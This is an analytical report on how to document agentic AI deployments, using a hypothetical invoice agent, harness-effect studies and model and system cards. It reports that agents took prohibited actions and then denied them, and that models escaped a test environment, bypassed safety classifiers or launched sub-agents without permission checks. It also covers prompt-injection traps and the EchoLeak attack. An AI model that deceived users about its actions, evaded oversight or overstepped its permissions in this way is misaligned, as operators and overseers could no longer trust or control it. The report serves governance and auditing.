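# Choosing the unit of record for documenting agentic AI deployments

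## What an agent deployment is made of and what its records are for

An AI agent is a computer system in which a trained model chooses actions and carries them out through software to complete a task someone has given it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork. They also keep documentation on their agents, which regulators, auditors or customers may ask to see. Anyone setting up this documentation has to decide what a single entry describes, known as the unit of record. There are several options, ranging from the trained model to a single execution of the agent.

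Choosing a unit of record is harder for agents than for most software because an agent's parts often come from different suppliers and change on different schedules. An agent system consists of at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools, according to *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

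### The invoice agent and its parts

A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads a mailbox, checks each invoice against the ledger and pays the supplier. Similar products already exist. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox, extracts the details from PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts a purchase invoice for a human supervisor to review. Unlike the hypothetical agent, it does not pay the supplier. If it creates a new supplier, that supplier stays blocked until a person lifts the block.

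The base model is the trained network that produces the agent's outputs, and its developer identifies it by name and version. In the invoice agent, it takes in the text of an email and writes what should happen next. A language model does not run a persistent loop of action by itself and becomes an agent only with memory and tools around it, as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026).

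That surrounding software is called the harness, or scaffold. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the harness assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, sorts the reply into text and tool calls, checks each call against the permission rules, executes what the rules allow, and adds the result to the session before the next turn. The harness also controls when the cycle stops. An agent can loop indefinitely if the harness doesn't limit the number of turns.

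Tools are the services that the model can use through the harness, such as the mailbox, the ledger and the bank. A permission lets the agent take an action or use a resource, with or without approval. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives three settings for each action: always allow, needs approval, and block. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent engineering, describes settings for the user, the project and the whole organisation, so the same agent can work under different rules in different places with no change to its model.

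Definitions of the harness vary. Anthropic lists the model, harness, tools and environment as four separate parts, and uses "harness" to mean mainly instructions and guardrails. Gertler and colleagues include tool interfaces and permissions among the harness's eight components. The wider definition suits a description of the whole layer. Record-keepers have a practical reason to keep tools and permissions separate, because a software supplier may ship the harness while the customer's own administrator decides which tools to connect and what the agent may do with them. The configuration is the exact combination of model, harness, instructions, tools and permissions in force at one moment.

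A task is a job for the agent, and a run is one execution of the agent on a task, from start to stop. In Microsoft's product each PDF becomes a separate task, so an email with three invoices attached produces three tasks. If the imaginary company's agent fails on one of them because the ledger is offline, and starts again an hour later, that makes two runs of one task. The second run may also go differently for reasons unrelated to the ledger. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, notes that behaviour varies between runs, and that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A description of the configuration therefore does not determine what happened in any one run.

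An instance is a particular running agent, distinguishable from others built from the same parts. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a user and a history of interaction, so one chat session is one instance. The paper compares an instance's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single Boeing 747 and can be used to look up that aircraft's incidents and maintenance. Its short definition does not address memory. It is harder to tell where one instance ends and the next begins when an invoice agent carries over notes from last month than when it starts every invoice with a blank session.

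### One day of changes

At eight in the morning, the invoice agent has tools to read mail, look up the ledger and draft transfers, which a clerk then sends from the bank's website. By mid-afternoon, the system has changed in several ways.

| Time | What happens | Model | Harness | Tools | Instances at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The working day begins | Version 2 | Release 4 | Mail, ledger, transfer drafts | Main agent |
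| 09:30 | The provider updates the model | Version 3 | Release 4 | Mail, ledger, transfer drafts | Main agent |
| 13:00 | An administrator adds a bank-payment tool | Version 3 | Release 4 | Mail, ledger, transfer drafts, bank payment | Main agent |
| 15:00 | The main agent starts a sub-agent for one job | Version 3 | Release 4 | The same four, for both | Main agent and sub-agent |

The new tool comes with a permission that lets payments up to €1,000 go out automatically, while larger ones wait for the clerk. The sub-agent works through forty old invoices from a single supplier. It has new instructions but the same model, harness, tools and permissions as the agent that started it.

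Some of these changes take effect without a restart. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, includes a notification that a server can send when it adds, removes or modifies tools, so that the connected software can refresh its list. A run may therefore end with a different set of tools than it started with. Whether a server supports the notification depends on its settings, so a harness cannot count on receiving one.

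### Counting the configurations

Why not document every configuration before the agent enters service? Suppose the company can choose among 3 versions of the model and 5 releases of the harness, and that its administrators can switch each of 10 tools on or off independently. Every tool doubles the number of possible sets, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, the empty one included. The number of configurations is

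3 × 5 × 1,024 = 15,360.

A reviewer who spent an hour on each would need 1,920 eight-hour days, or more than seven working years, and adding an eleventh tool would double that time.

This count is still too low because it leaves out permissions. If each tool can be blocked, allowed with approval, or always allowed, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements of the tools and 885,735 configurations, not counting changes to the instructions.

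There are too many possible configurations to document each one in advance, but most will never exist. The invoice agent's main instance went through three in one day, which a company could easily record. A company may therefore still be able to record each configuration as it occurs.

Filing by component takes fewer entries than filing by configuration, but it doesn't record which parts were working together at a given time or how they behave in combination. Three model versions, five harness releases and ten tools need 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 entries, and a new tool adds one more, whereas it would double the number of configurations. Yet the same model can score several times higher in one harness than in another. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies adopting agents, warns of a similar problem with groups of agents, which may breach policy as a whole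 even if each agent has passed certification.

Gertler and colleagues suggest a middle option, in which the record for each release lists what may change, what may not, who can authorise a change and how the system enforces the limits. An approver can then accept a range of configurations in one decision. This seems the most workable way to handle the number of possible configurations, though its value depends on how wide the range is. For example, an approval for any subset of the ten tools covers both an agent that can only read mail and one that can empty the bank account.

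### Five purposes, and the unit each one favours

A company wants several things from its records, and most disagreements about the right unit come from people who have different purposes in mind.

One purpose of the records is to support approval before use. The finance director who decides whether the invoice agent may access the bank account needs to know what it could do there and who would supervise it. For this, the World Economic Forum proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each deployment, meaning one agent system in one workflow. If the company also used the same software for travel expenses, it would need a second profile. The Forum argues in its playbook that the same underlying agent presents very different risks depending on whether it can write to outsiders, alter records or trigger payments. Liu likewise separates approval of a model from approval of a system.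 A file on the base model is too general for the finance director, and there are no runs to log yet.

Controlling changes requires a smaller unit of record, the single change. A change is material, and so needs its own entry, if it could alter what the agent does or may do. Gertler and colleagues apply a strict test, under which a change is material if it alters the configuration of any of their eight components, the model paired with the harness, or the ability to retain and reverse changes. The entry records the old and new values, who or what requested the change, its authorisation, how long it was in effect and any reversal. The World Economic Forum also wants a versioned entry for each material change, but asks for fresh approval only when the change affects the agent's practical mandate. The bank-payment tool plainly affects the mandate. The model update is arguable, because it may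 leave what the agent can do unchanged but alter how the agent does it. Starting the sub-agent changes no setting if the harness already allowed delegation, so it might not appear in a change log.

It matters a good deal for attribution, which means tying an action to whoever or whatever performed it. At 15:20 the main agent and the sub-agent can both send money with the same bank credential, and the bank can't tell them apart. Chan and colleagues observe that software services usually issue access tokens for a specific user or device, and that user accounts separate only the activities of different users' systems. The instance is therefore the better unit for attribution. Chan and colleagues would also link an instance's identifier to those of any instances it creates, so that an investigator could trace the sub-agent to its parent.

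The World Economic Forum treats a coordinating agent and its sub-agents as one system. This is reasonable for approval, because the company has to answer for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't help an investigator find out which of two agents sent a payment. Finer identification also has drawbacks, including for privacy, and Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with it, mainly where an AI system can have large effects, as in financial transactions like the invoice agent's.

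Reconstructing a failure means working out how one event led to the next, so the natural unit of record is the run. The run log is the time-ordered record of the run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where kept, reasoning text. A configuration record can establish that the payment tool was available at 15:20, but it cannot explain why the agent used it on a particular invoice. The log is not enough on its own. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for activity logs together with system documentation, change logs and details of the tools. The log also has to be checked against what actually happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the invoice agent, the equivalent check is against the bank statement.

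The last purpose is learning across cases. Its unit is the incident, an event in which an agent's use caused harm or nearly did, and the difficulty is deciding which incidents to group together. Ezell and colleagues want every report to give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can aggregate incidents involving the same system. The base model was too coarse a unit for approving the invoice agent, but it is useful here because many agents in a company may share one model, and the World Economic Forum notes that a single flaw in it can spread across all of them. But if the fault lies in the bank-payment tool, that tool's other users need to know, whatever models they run. Nobody can tell beforehand which grouping will matter, so including only one identifier in an incident report means guessing the cause.

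### Five audit questions

Auditability is how far an outsider can use a record to establish what happened and whether it was allowed. For any action by an agent, such as a payment that leaves the company's account at 15:20, the outsider has to answer five questions.

1. What acted? A full answer gives the model version, the harness release and the instance, here the main agent or its sub-agent.
2. With what authority? The answer identifies the permission that covered the payment, the person who granted it, and any approval that the payment itself required.
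3. After what changes? For the invoice agent this means at least the 09:30 model update and the 13:00 tool, with the state before and after each.
4. In what sequence? The outsider needs the order of emails, ledger checks, tool calls and approvals that ended in the payment.
5. Has it happened before? The answer depends on finding earlier cases that share a relevant part or cause, in this company or elsewhere.

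Developers can often answer questions that outsiders cannot. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. An outsider can learn from the public advisories which product was involved and that the malicious text came in through an inbox the agent could read. The advisories don't contain the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text or the change logs for Copilot's defences, which investigators would also need to work out why the agent complied and whether the fix was adequate.

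## How much the harness changes what a model does

A company that files its test results under the base model assumes that the model largely determines how the agent behaves. Suppose the finance director in the invoice example has a good test report on version 3 of the model, but the testers used a different harness from the company's own. The report is useful only if the model behaves much the same way in both harnesses. Researchers have tested whether this holds, mostly during 2026, by putting the same model into different harnesses.

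### How to measure a harness effect

To test whether the harness matters, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed, swap the harness, and compare the scores. A gap between two scores isn't enough to show a harness effect, because scores also vary between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which one agent's scores differed by up to 6 percentage points across ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A fair comparison therefore also needs repeated runs with the same model, harness and tasks. If swapping the harness changes the score no more than rerunning does, the swap has had no detectable effect.

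With several models and harnesses, researchers can also work out how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write every score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun deviation

The model effect is the difference between one model's average across all harnesses and the overall mean. The harness effect is the difference between one harness's average across all models and the overall mean. The interaction is the part of a model-harness pair's average score that the overall mean and these two effects don't account for, and the rerun deviation is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the squares of these four terms, summed over all runs, add up exactly to the total variation, so each source's share can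 be given as a percentage.

Some invented scores show why the interaction needs its own term.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Both harnesses average 60, so the harness effect is zero. The model effects are +5 and −5. For model A in harness 1, adding the effects to the overall average gives 60 + 5 + 0 = 65. The actual score is 70, so the interaction is +5. The other three cells also have interactions of 5 points, up or down, so the model and the interaction each account for half the variation. Changing the harness moves each model's score by 10 points, but in opposite directions, so the harness averages don't show the change.

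Wang and colleagues applied this to five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in five harnesses. Their 107 medical tasks covered clinical calculations, searches of long patient histories, data workflows and hospital web portals. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and reruns for 18%.

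The model is the best single predictor, but it leaves 42% of the variation unexplained. The shares vary by type of work. For patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variation. For data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, reruns accounted for 40% and the model for only 36%.

Much of the difference between harnesses came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, answer rates differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. Scores on the questions that a model answered in every harness usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while two other harnesses usually produced a scorable answer.

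Wang and colleagues also built their own harness, in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. On the web-portal tasks, removing the written plan that the harness showed the model on every turn cut GPT-OSS-120B's median run from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the same tasks didn't change. The effect of even a single harness feature can therefore depend on the model.

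### Large gaps in capability scores

Some public results show far bigger gaps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs the same models in several harnesses, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects its results on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for software work, and 34% in the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score also fell by 34 points, from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48.

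From results like these, Zhang and colleagues argue that when comparable frontier models do long tasks, the harness often causes at least as much variation in scores as the model does. They say a full grid of models and harnesses would refute this if the choice of model caused more of the variation. *MedicalHarness* is such a grid, and across its five models the choice of model mattered more for all four kinds of task. But those models have 26 to 120 billion parameters and are not frontier models, so the claim doesn't cover them. When Wang and colleagues kept only three of the five, the harness mattered more for patient histories. The relative size of the two effects depends heavily on which models and harnesses are in the grid, so no single percentage can describe the harness's share of the variation.

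*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) tested 22 combinations of model and harness on 50 mobile app development tasks, and the best solved 12%. Gertler and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.5 reached that score (six tasks) in the code editor Cursor but only 2% (one task) in the open-source harness OpenCode, a sixfold difference. Even if Cursor's six tasks included OpenCode's one, the results differed on only five tasks. If each harness were equally likely to come out ahead on each of those five, a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). The gap may well be real, but the sixfold ratio is an unreliable estimate of its size.

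*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks. A script checked the finished files and gave partial credit for each requirement they met, but gave a zero if the agent had leaked sensitive data or taken a prohibited action. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

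No harness was best for every model, and six of the seven scored highest with at least one model. Yao and colleagues ran each model and harness combination only once, so it is hard to tell the smaller gaps from random variation between runs, especially since each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of seven scores. Such variation cannot plausibly explain the Qwen result, however.

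Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, but this depended on what counted as success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and one of the steadier scores, but the share of tasks it fully completed still differed by 9 points between harnesses. That share would matter to a company that needs invoices processed completely.

Gaps between harnesses can also look small because the tasks are easy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which has 642 coding tasks, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points across three harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so the harness had little room to change their scores. A third model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points overall, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 in one harness and 32 in another.

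### Harness swaps that look like reruns

The best evidence against a large harness effect comes from Liu and Han. They ran seven models in three everyday coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), with repeated runs for every model, and counted flips, which are tasks that an agent passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

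No harness led consistently across the seven models. Liu and Han also ran four models on a larger set of 445 tasks and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The harness affected cost more clearly. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

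The reruns also exposed a false positive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant within that run and would have been reported as a harness effect if it had been the only run. Over both runs, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

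Two differences were too large to dismiss in this way. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses on the 445 tasks, probably because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended at the limit, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, and the result held up over two runs.

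Liu and Han found little difference on average, while the leaderboard shows gaps of 34 points, because they compared three mature harnesses on work that all three handle well, whereas the leaderboard compares a specialised harness with a general one. Scores also depend on how a harness is connected to the test. In another study that they cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A company that uses a popular coding agent for ordinary coding can probably expect differences closer to the small ones Liu and Han found. A company that has built its own harness for paying invoices has less reason to expect this.

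One experiment with customer-service agents was too small to establish a harness effect or rule one out. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in each of the four harness variants that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing the variant moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of the models. But each combination had only 15 tasks, so 0.267 amounts to four tasks, and scores varied between reruns by about as much as the spread. None of the differences was statistically significant.

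The same team's main experiment is more informative because it shows that a harness can remove the model's influence altogether. The task was to download pages of trade records, discard duplicates and submit the rest. In one harness, fixed code retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the data, and the results were identical for seven different models. In a second harness, the models had to do all of this themselves, and their accuracy ranged from perfect to zero. A record of which model was used would have helped predict the results only in the second harness.

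### Safety results

An agent can be equally competent in two harnesses and still break more rules in one of them. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated retail bank with 156 customer cases, such as a request to withdraw from a loan after the deadline. Four open-weight models handled every case in five harnesses:

- a fixed workflow that looked up the relevant facts in advance
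- a loop in which the model called one tool at a time
- the same loop, with the bank's rules available only through a search tool
- the same loop, with a long customer history added
- the same loop, with a second copy of the model reviewing each action and message

Huyut counted a case as correct if the agent did everything the rules required and nothing they prohibited. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct cases ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. For qwen3.8-flash-next, the range was 11.5 points. It was the most compliant of the four models with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the range was 1.9 points, with no detectable harness effect. The test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that the harness affects some models more than others is suggestive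 but falls short of the usual significance threshold.

The harness also affected what the agents told customers. In about a quarter of the cases with a violation, the agent took a prohibited action and then denied taking it. The share was 41% in the fixed workflow, where the model listed its actions before writing its message. The model sometimes corrected a date calculation between those two steps, when it could no longer change the list.

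Other safety studies have found little effect. Huyut cites one by Gringras in which the harness explained 0.5% of the variation in six models' safety scores, and another by Hu and colleagues in which coding agents caused harm at nearly the same rate in three harnesses. Gringras used question-answering tests, which give a harness less to do than a bank's tools would. Gringras also found large effects for particular models, despite the small average.

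*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a trap, such as a tool description with instructions to send passwords along with a routine query. Each task also had a harmless version to test whether the agent could do the work. Scripts checked for actual harm, for example by looking for the passwords in a server's records. Each agent attempted each task four times, and the task was counted as harmful if any attempt caused harm. The table gives the percentage of tasks with harm for five of the eleven models, leaving out tasks whose harmless version the agent couldn't reliably complete.

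| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | not run | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. For the eight other models run in both harnesses, the harm rate differed by at most 5.2 points between the two. A tester who had tried only those eight would have concluded that switching harnesses was safe.

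Feng and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for the safety of stronger models. Their evidence is that stronger models more often cause harm in one harness but avoid it in another on the same task. The overall rates support this conclusion less clearly. Qwen3.5-27B, which they class as weak, varied by 11.4 points across harnesses, more than GPT-5.6-Sol or Kimi-K3. The weakest models also cause harm on nearly every task in every harness, so their results can show little difference between harnesses.

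One possible mechanism is the wording of the harness's instructions. The Codex instructions tell the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the request. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to make internal support files downloadable without a login. The model's reasoning text noted that this would expose customer data and mentioned pausing as an option, but then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously, and the model went ahead. In another Codex run of the same task, Kimi-K3 stopped. The wording can't fully explain the result for GLM-5.3, since Kimi-K3 had the same instructions and its overall rate hardly rose.

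Feng and colleagues also ran Codex without its usual approvals and built-in sandbox, and Claude Code without its permission checks. Their figures are therefore probably a poor guide to how these harnesses perform with the safeguards on.

OpenAI, which makes both Codex and the GPT models, reports that Codex can reduce one harmful behavior more than 100-fold. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company built an evaluation of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its assigned task. Its technical report on the incident states that this propensity "can drop to less than one-percent relative to baseline" with the production version of Codex and its system prompt. The baseline was the lighter, generic kind of prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

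OpenAI calls the experiments behind this figure preliminary, and "can drop" suggests a favourable case rather than an average. The ratio also doesn't show how much risk remains, since a hundredfold drop leaves a rate of 0.5% if it started at 50% but 0.01% if it started at 1%. The comparison changed the harness and the system prompt together, and the production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so the prompt alone might account for much of the drop. Gertler and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a general safety multiplier. The result does show that testing a research model in a bare setting can be very misleading about the product, in this case by making it look far more dangerous than it is.

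### Filing results under the pair

If interactions between model and harness were negligible, a company could file its test results by component and add up the effects. It would test every model in one harness and one model in every harness, then assume that a change of harness has the same effect on all models. With the 3 model versions and 5 harness releases from the invoice example, the company could predict the scores of all 15 pairs from 3 + 5 − 1 = 7 tests.

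In the *Harness-Bench* scores, a harness's effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another. Moving from OpenCode to Goose raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 71.0 to 71.5. Adding the same half point to GPT-5.6 Terra's OpenCode score predicts 67.6 in Goose, which is close enough for most purposes to the 69.6 that Yao and colleagues measured. The same method predicts 65.6 for Qwen3.8-27B, but its measured score was 25.9. Nothing in the separate records for the model and the harness would have indicated this drop. GLM-5.3's jump in Codex is the same kind of prediction failure, with worse consequences.

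Test results should therefore be filed under the combination of model and harness that produced them. Each entry should also list the versions and settings of both, because a limit on reply length or a missing approval step can decide the outcome. It should include the number of tasks and the spread between reruns, because without them nobody can tell whether a 4-point drop after an update reflects a real change or chance variation.

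This is practical if the company tests only the pairs it uses. Liu and Han calculate that a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires about 445 tasks. Testing all 15 pairs twice on each task would take 13,350 attempts, but the invoice agent used only two pairs on the day described earlier.

Frequent harness releases are a bigger problem. Popular coding harnesses ship more than two a day, according to a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that Liu and Han cite. In the same study, a fixed model's score did not improve significantly over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, while token use nearly doubled. Repeating the full test for every release would probably be wasteful. It seems more sensible to run a short check for most releases and the full test when the instructions, limits or approval rules change, though a short check could miss a pairing as unusual as GLM-5.3 and Codex.

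A record of the model alone is still worth keeping because some weaknesses appear in every harness. In Huyut's bank, the agents had to work out whether a customer was still within the 14-day period for withdrawing from a loan. In all five harnesses, they handled only 67% to 71% of these cases correctly. Adding a reviewer made no difference, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. Anyone planning to use one of those models for work with deadlines would want to know this, whichever harness they used.

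## Model cards and system cards

A weakness that appears in every harness belongs in a record of the model itself. The usual record is the model card, a short document on a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format for any trained model, but its two example models each did a single narrow job, one detecting smiles in photographs and the other detecting toxic comments.

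### The original model card

Mitchell and colleagues were responding to biases discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. Buyers had little chance of spotting this in advance from the documentation that came with models at the time.

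The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. Seven of them hold facts about the model and its tests:

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds |
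| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |

The other two cover ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The card's main purpose is to break down results by factor, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a face detector is right on 950 of 1,000 test photographs, or 95%. It could be right on 891 of 900 lighter-skinned faces (99%) but only 59 of 100 darker-skinned ones (59%). A buyer who sees the breakdown can reject the model. Mitchell and colleagues also expected software developers to use the card when designing products around a model, and people harmed by a model to use it when seeking a remedy. The version number would let readers match known bugs to the right model.

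Model cards work best for a fixed model with a stated use. A smile detector gives much the same score for the same photograph in any product, and its developer can say what the score is for. An agent's model has a far wider range of uses. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al., 2019) lets developers define the intended use as broadly as they like, so a card could list "office work" and leave a finance director unsure whether that includes paying suppliers.

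The factors section could cover harnesses, since it already covers instruments and environments. A developer could list several harnesses there with a score for each, which would have shown GLM-5.3's jump in harmful behaviour when it ran in Codex. But a developer can list only the harnesses it knows about and can run, which wouldn't include the invoice company's in-house software.

### From model to system

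A system card is a developer's report on a released model or product, including its safeguards and safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole path from data to model to product. Meta has published 22 system cards for the AI behind Facebook and Instagram, including the systems that rank posts. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same term for their reports on new models, so their unit of record is a model release, whereas Meta's is a product feature.

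Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat argue that most system cards still concentrate on the model and leave out the servers, caches, data connectors and access controls around it. Their example is an assistant that answers questions from a company's documents. Its risk often depends less on the base model than on who can read the document store, what the connectors can reach and how long the cache keeps data.

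### Two developers' cards in late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one set of model weights with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks some requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. In each section, Anthropic states which of the two it tested. Unless Anthropic says otherwise, the results come from the final model rather than an earlier training snapshot.

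Some of Anthropic's tests cover agents at work. They check how the model responds when someone tries to use Claude Code for malicious purposes, and they measure its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, with separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A company that builds its own agent on the model writes its own instructions, so it can't assume the same improvement.

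The card also reports findings from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal deployment. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. The findings are useful to the invoice company because its agent also starts sub-agents. But the rate comes from Anthropic's own tasks and software, and the customer's harness determines whether a sub-agent can start without those checks.

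OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and has chapters on internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes several tests specific to agents, which check whether the model respects automatic review and warnings, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. OpenAI also used a simulation based on its internal Codex traffic to forecast misaligned behaviour. The simulation is probably a better guide to Codex than a standard benchmark, though OpenAI's internal work may be very different from its customers' work.

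Readers also need the test conditions to interpret a headline result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares how often two models went beyond an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The comparison gives the safeguard condition only for the older model. If the newer one had safeguards on, they could account for some of the drop. The announcement also reports that computer-use tasks finish 1.9 times faster, and attributes this to the new model and an updated Codex harness. A company using GPT-6 Astra in another harness would get only the model's share of that gain.

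Neither developer could have documented the invoice agent's ledger connection, its €1,000 payment limit or its instructions, because the customer chose them. OpenAI offers the GPT-6.2 models through ChatGPT Work, Codex and an API, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and API customers can supply their own harness. The makers of the coding agent Devin put GPT-6 Astra into their harness on launch day.

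### When developers update the cards

Both companies keep change logs for their cards. Anthropic's logs consist mostly of corrections. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic fixed two model names and removed a quotation that had come from a different model.

A more important revision came in June, two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic corrected figures and spelling, and rewrote its description of a safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models. When the new version of the safeguard triggers, an Opus model takes over from Fable 5. A customer who sends a request to Fable 5 may therefore get the answer from a different model, and a log that lists only the requested model would then be wrong about which model acted.

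A new card usually comes with a new model. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The gaps were 84 and 69 days. A coding harness that ships two releases a day would go through 138 in the shorter gap. Even a card that is fully accurate about the model does not document most of those changes.

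Many other developers do worse than Anthropic at keeping their documentation accurate. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen et al., 2025) describes model cards as static in practice and hard to maintain across versions, and system cards as expensive to write and update. Anthropic's quick corrections show that a well-funded developer can keep its own document accurate, but they don't help a customer whose tools have just changed.

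### Filing by product: the AI Agent Index

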